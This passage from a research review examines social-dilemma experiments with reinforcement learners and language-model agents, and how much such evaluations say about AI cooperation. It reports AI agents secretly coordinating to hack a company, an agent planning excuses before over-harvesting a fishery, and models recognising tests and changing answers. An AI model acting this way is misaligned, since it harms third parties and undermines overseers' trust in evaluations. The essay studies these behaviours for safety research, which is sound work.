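Here c is how much the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, an agent that cleans 2 units less than average loses about 5.4, while one that cleans 2 units more loses about 0.36. In the anonymous condition, the researchers corrupted the information about who had cleaned, so the agents could no longer follow this motive properly.

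A second similarity is more informative because the reward did not specify how to share the work. In identifiable groups, both people and agents took turns in the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is simply easier to discover, since a player in the orchard can see a cleaner come back and the apples thin out soon afterwards. The similarity is also loose, as the published test statistics imply that identifiability accounted for about 71 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in turn-taking among agents, but only about 9 per cent among people.

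The experiment also counts against some other explanations of human cooperation. Agents with inequity aversion or a social value orientation respond to how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them. The researchers therefore expect anonymity to make no difference to such agents, whereas it sharply reduced cleaning by people. An agent can clean as much as a person does for different reasons. The researchers do not claim that reputation motivates people, only that no other model so far reproduces the effect of anonymity.

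### Language models in place of people

Language-model agents cost less than human participants, and some researchers now use them as substitutes. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, checked this practice against an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Two cooperators earn 7 each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. Players can therefore gain by defecting against a cooperator, but they have no need to defect out of fear, because against a defector they earn 0 either way.

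The researchers called the two choices "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make the game harder to recognise. They first tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates. They chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation rate was closest to people's. The table shows how often players cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
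|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, neighbours change every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, neighbours change | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

People and agents had fairly close average rates of cooperation, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But the agents usually differed from one another much less than people did. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, imaginary players who cooperated at random, at the average human rate, matched the spread of behaviour among individual people better than the language models did.

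The agents also followed different rules from people. People's responses to cooperative neighbours depended consistently on whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. On the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved the match with people in some respects but did not correct these rules.

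Such agents might be good enough to forecast average cooperation under similar conditions. But their individual rules were wrong, so they are not suitable for predicting how people would react to a fine or a new neighbour.

Other comparisons have similar results but are harder to use. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies of language models and people in games, but takes most of its figures from abstracts. In the clearest one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and people in 37 per cent. This result doesn't fit Teo's proposal that models reproduce the textbook solution where people deviate from it, because the textbook solution to this game is to defect.

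### Science teams on a shared budget

Results may also fail to carry over from one kind of AI to another. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), it is unclear whether findings about reinforcement learners apply to language-model agents, because the two differ so much. Findings about language models playing games may likewise not apply to language models doing real work.

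Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested that step directly in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six games and then do scientific work in teams. Each game had ten players in two groups of five.

| Game | Each player chooses | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | An effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus own effort |
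| Common pool | How many tokens to take, up to 10, from a pool of 100 | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what is left |
| Common pool with fines | The same, then fines for members of own group | The same, minus 1 per fine token spent and 2 per token received |
| Collective risk | A contribution from 0 to 10 in each of ten rounds | Whatever was saved, with a 50% risk of losing it all if the group total is below 100 |
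| O-ring | How many units to withdraw, up to 10, from a pool of 200 | 20 if both groups produce enough, minus units withdrawn |
| Public goods | How to split 10 tokens between self, own group and everyone | Tokens kept, plus a share of each fund |

In the common pool, each extra token a player takes earns that player 1 and reduces their share of the remainder by only 0.3, so a selfish player takes 10. If everyone does this, each earns 10, whereas each would earn 30 if nobody took anything. The players receive the regrown pool immediately, so they have no stock to protect for later.

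The models came close to the best group outcome in 64 per cent of weakest-link games but in only 0.5 per cent of common-pool games. Some of the small models chose high numbers across the different games. They put in nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly everything from the common pool, and contributed about 9 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, when 1 each would have been enough. High effort from these models is therefore poor evidence that they are disposed to cooperate.

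Models that reason before answering were not clearly less cooperative than the others. This is further evidence against the general claim that reasoning makes models selfish, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

For the scientific work, four teams of two or three agents took turns. The first prepared a dataset, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote the report. The agents could run Python code, exchange files and messages, and ask another team to redo its work. All the teams shared one budget of 50 cents to 10 dollars, from which the system deducted the cost of every word the agents read or wrote. The datasets covered animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. They were artificial, so the researchers knew the correct findings.

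The researchers ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 conditions. GPT-5.4-mini scored each report on accuracy (whether it found the real patterns), quality (whether it used sound methods and gave specific results) and completeness (how many of seven required sections had real content). A second AI judge's scores correlated strongly with these on quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less strongly on accuracy (0.59).

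The next table shows how the scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed for a model one standard deviation higher on a game measure. The estimates control for the other game measures, model size, model type and three benchmark scores.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taken from common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain sign) |
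| Taken from common pool with fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawn in O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Given to own group in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Models that took more from the common pool tended to write less accurate reports, but the judge rated those reports much higher for quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these models generate more material at each stage. If so, a judge that rewards methods and specific numbers may have given high scores for volume rather than rigour.

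However, the size of that association is misleading on its own. A difference of 0.651 would cover most of the scale, and the version with fines has a large estimate in the opposite direction. Models that take a lot in one version probably take a lot in the other. For a model one standard deviation greedier in both versions, the two estimates nearly cancel, leaving a combined difference of +0.131 for quality and −0.045 for accuracy.

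Only O-ring withdrawal had a clear association in the same direction with all three scores. In this game, a player who withdraws nothing reduces the whole group's output to zero, so high withdrawal does not fit the paper's occasional description of it as disengaging from the team. The best outcome is for everyone to withdraw 6, the smallest equal amount with which both groups succeed. If everyone withdraws 10, both groups still succeed, but each player wastes 4 units. The measure may therefore capture wastefulness, which could plausibly hurt a team on a budget.

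Cooperation in general did not predict better science. Models that gave more to their own group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete.

### Why 41 models cannot show cause

Kumar and colleagues present their results as associations, and the design supports no stronger claim. Each model has one score per game, however many reports it writes, so the 17,388 runs contain only 41 different sets of game scores. The models come from 12 families, and those within a family share much of their training. Any other difference between the models could produce the pattern. The controls cover knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but not, for example, skill with tools, which matters greatly in the science task.

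The intervals around the estimates are also probably too narrow. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so it counts the roughly 85 conditions run with the same model as independent evidence. The effects of six game measures and five other traits also have to be separated using only 41 models.

To show that cooperativeness improves a model's work, an experimenter has to change how cooperative the model is without changing anything else about it. The study came closest to this with a prompt that told agents to think about what others know and want. This was the one change that made models more cooperative in the games, and it moved them slightly nearer the best group outcome, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the science task, the prompt raised completeness by only 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

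The science task may also not have posed a commons problem. The agents had a common goal and no private earnings, so none of them gained by spending the others' share. The budget also seemed not to matter, since neither a twentyfold difference in its size nor hiding it from the agents had a detectable effect on any of the three scores. The study may have measured how well models divide up a job when a shared resource is seldom scarce.

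A stronger experiment could train cooperative and selfish versions of the same model, as Piche and colleagues did for simple games. After checking that both versions could still analyse data equally well, the researchers would put them in science teams where each team earned credit for its own part and the budget could run out.

### High-stakes choices in realistic stories

Researchers can also move closer to real systems by keeping the simple payoffs and making the story realistic. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 dilemmas, each with the payoffs of one of six classic two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Across 15 models, 39 per cent of choices were not the ones best for both sides together.

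The averages don't show how much the results depend on the game. The table gives how often five of the models chose what was best for the pair.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash mostly cooperated when it had no reason to defect against a cooperative partner, and mostly defected when exploiting that partner gave a higher payoff, as a selfish player that trusts its partner would. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always resisted the temptation to exploit its partner, yet cooperated less often in the Stag Hunt, which has no such temptation. A single cooperativeness score would be inaccurate for both models, so a result from one kind of dilemma may not carry over even to another dilemma of the same length and style.

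These scenarios have realistic subjects but an unrealistic format. The model reads a few paragraphs that spell out all four outcomes, picks one of two options and never sees what happens next.

### What small worlds leave out

Four things are usually missing from the simulations, and each could change whether a learned value holds up.

- Tools. A GovSim agent states a number and the program carries out the catch. An agent with code, files and a budget can waste a resource through a careless loop or a request for unnecessary work, without ever deciding to take more than its share.
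- Open-ended action. The designers of an orchard list every possible move, so they know in advance every way to be greedy. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a real case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, something no agent in an orchard could attempt.
- Long histories. Most of the language-model games last between 5 and 20 rounds, and the *GT-HARMBENCH* dilemmas last one. One more remembered round was enough to reverse Llama-4-Scout's behaviour, so nobody should assume that behaviour over twelve rounds will persist over a thousand.
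- Contested values. The experimenter decides what counts as a fair share and writes it into the hidden score. Outside the simulation, the people who depend on a resource often disagree about this, and an agent has to act before they have settled it.

Adding all four at once would make a failure very hard to explain. The science teams had tools and a fairly open task, so it is unclear whether greed, clumsiness or poor coordination weakened their reports.

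### The case against simulated dilemmas as evaluations

Cecilia Tilli accepts that such dilemmas illustrate the problem well, but in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* she argues that they are a poor basis for judging whether an AI system is safe. She gives four reasons why we can't be confident that an agent that cooperates in such a dilemma will also cooperate in the real world.

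Her first point is that a simple dilemma is easy to interpret but too unrealistic for its results to generalise, while a complex one makes it hard to tell cooperativeness from the ability to reason. The orchard and the science teams illustrate both problems.

Language models react strongly to details that don't affect the payoffs. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, contributing up to 10 points a round. Some were told that their opponent was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was a copy of themselves. In the first experiment, this changed average contributions by as much as 4.2 points. The researchers then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasons. The largest difference was then 1.3 points, and most were under half a point.

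Some results are less fragile. Kumar and colleagues also tried a second wording of their games and found no clear effect on how close models came to the best group outcome. But this finding is an average over 41 models, which could stay the same even if some models did better with the new wording and others did worse.

Tilli's third objection is that current models do not pursue goals very strategically, so their cooperation may come from incompetence and give false reassurance. This objection has weakened over time, as she expected. The Claude agents in the OpenHarvest orchard stopped holding back after reasoning about their rivals, and an agent in the *Social Priors* fishery planned its excuses before taking its catch. But many recent models still drain resources that a far-sighted selfish agent would protect, so an evaluator cannot assume competence.

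### Recognising a test

Her last objection is that a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A small reinforcement learner cannot do this in any meaningful sense, because it has no experience outside the orchard. But a language model was trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, and it may recognize a prompt about five fishers who each name a catch as a test, since the prompt looks very little like ordinary work.

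Cobben and colleagues used another model to search ten of the tested models' written reasoning about their dilemmas for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its answer to pass. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of samples overall and in no more than 2 per cent for any one model.

This result is mildly reassuring about those dilemmas, but it is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the check required both recognition and a change of behaviour. The result also comes from short stories about weapons and elections, which may be harder to recognise as textbook games than a fishery with round numbers.

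Models sometimes comment on the experimenter. In the first experiment by Long and Teplica, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that "the human" had restated the rules, perhaps to make it reconsider its strategy, and in one game it counted these reminders up to seven. Such remarks were rare, but the researchers removed the reminders from the next experiment because of them.

Neutral labels such as "GREEN" and "BROWN" can hide which game a model is playing, but not that it is playing a game. Unnatural partners can also reveal that it is being tested. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that generates games to provoke chosen behaviours. People who judged whether the opponents acted realistically accepted 13 of 30 episodes with fully scripted opponents, and 29 of 30 when a script made the crucial moves and a language model handled everything else. A test partner that always limits its harvest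 should therefore probably take a fixed harvest by script but talk like any other agent.

### Studying properties of agents

Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties of the agent instead of scoring whole scenarios. Some studies would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and others would test how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. Her list, which grew out of a workshop, includes altruism, spite, how steeply an agent discounts the future, whether it keeps costly commitments, whether it follows norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could measure each property with many different tasks, so that no single story or wording decided the result. Some of those tasks might also look more like ordinary work, which would make them harder to recognise as tests.

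She separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so. She also warns that the tendencies of today's models mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless, so they may be weak evidence about future agents built for other purposes.

If researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one, their earlier analysis may lose its value, a weakness of the proposal that Tilli partly acknowledges. "Cooperativeness" would have been a bad choice of property for Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated in one game but not in another. Measuring a property in isolation can also mislead researchers, as it would have in Borah's study, where the models' answers to questions did not match how they played. Tilli's later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), adds properties that appear only when agents interact,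 which an evaluator could not measure with a questionnaire.

In her scheme, simulations still serve to test hypotheses. Researchers would first predict a group's behaviour from the measured properties of its agents, then run the group to check the prediction. *Fig* partly resembles this approach because it compares altered games with matched controls where these are available. In those comparisons, the alterations raised the rate at which models attempted the behaviour under study by an average of 10.9 per cent. Without the controls, researchers might have attributed all of the attempts to the alterations.

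The shared energy reserve would suit this approach. Steep discounting could explain why the models drained it, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could not tell whether it was the cause. Researchers could measure how the same models trade off present and future rewards in tasks unrelated to energy or sharing. If the models discounted steeply there too, that would support the explanation and help predict which other resources they would drain. If they did not, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps how they understood the refill rule or what they expected the other households to do.
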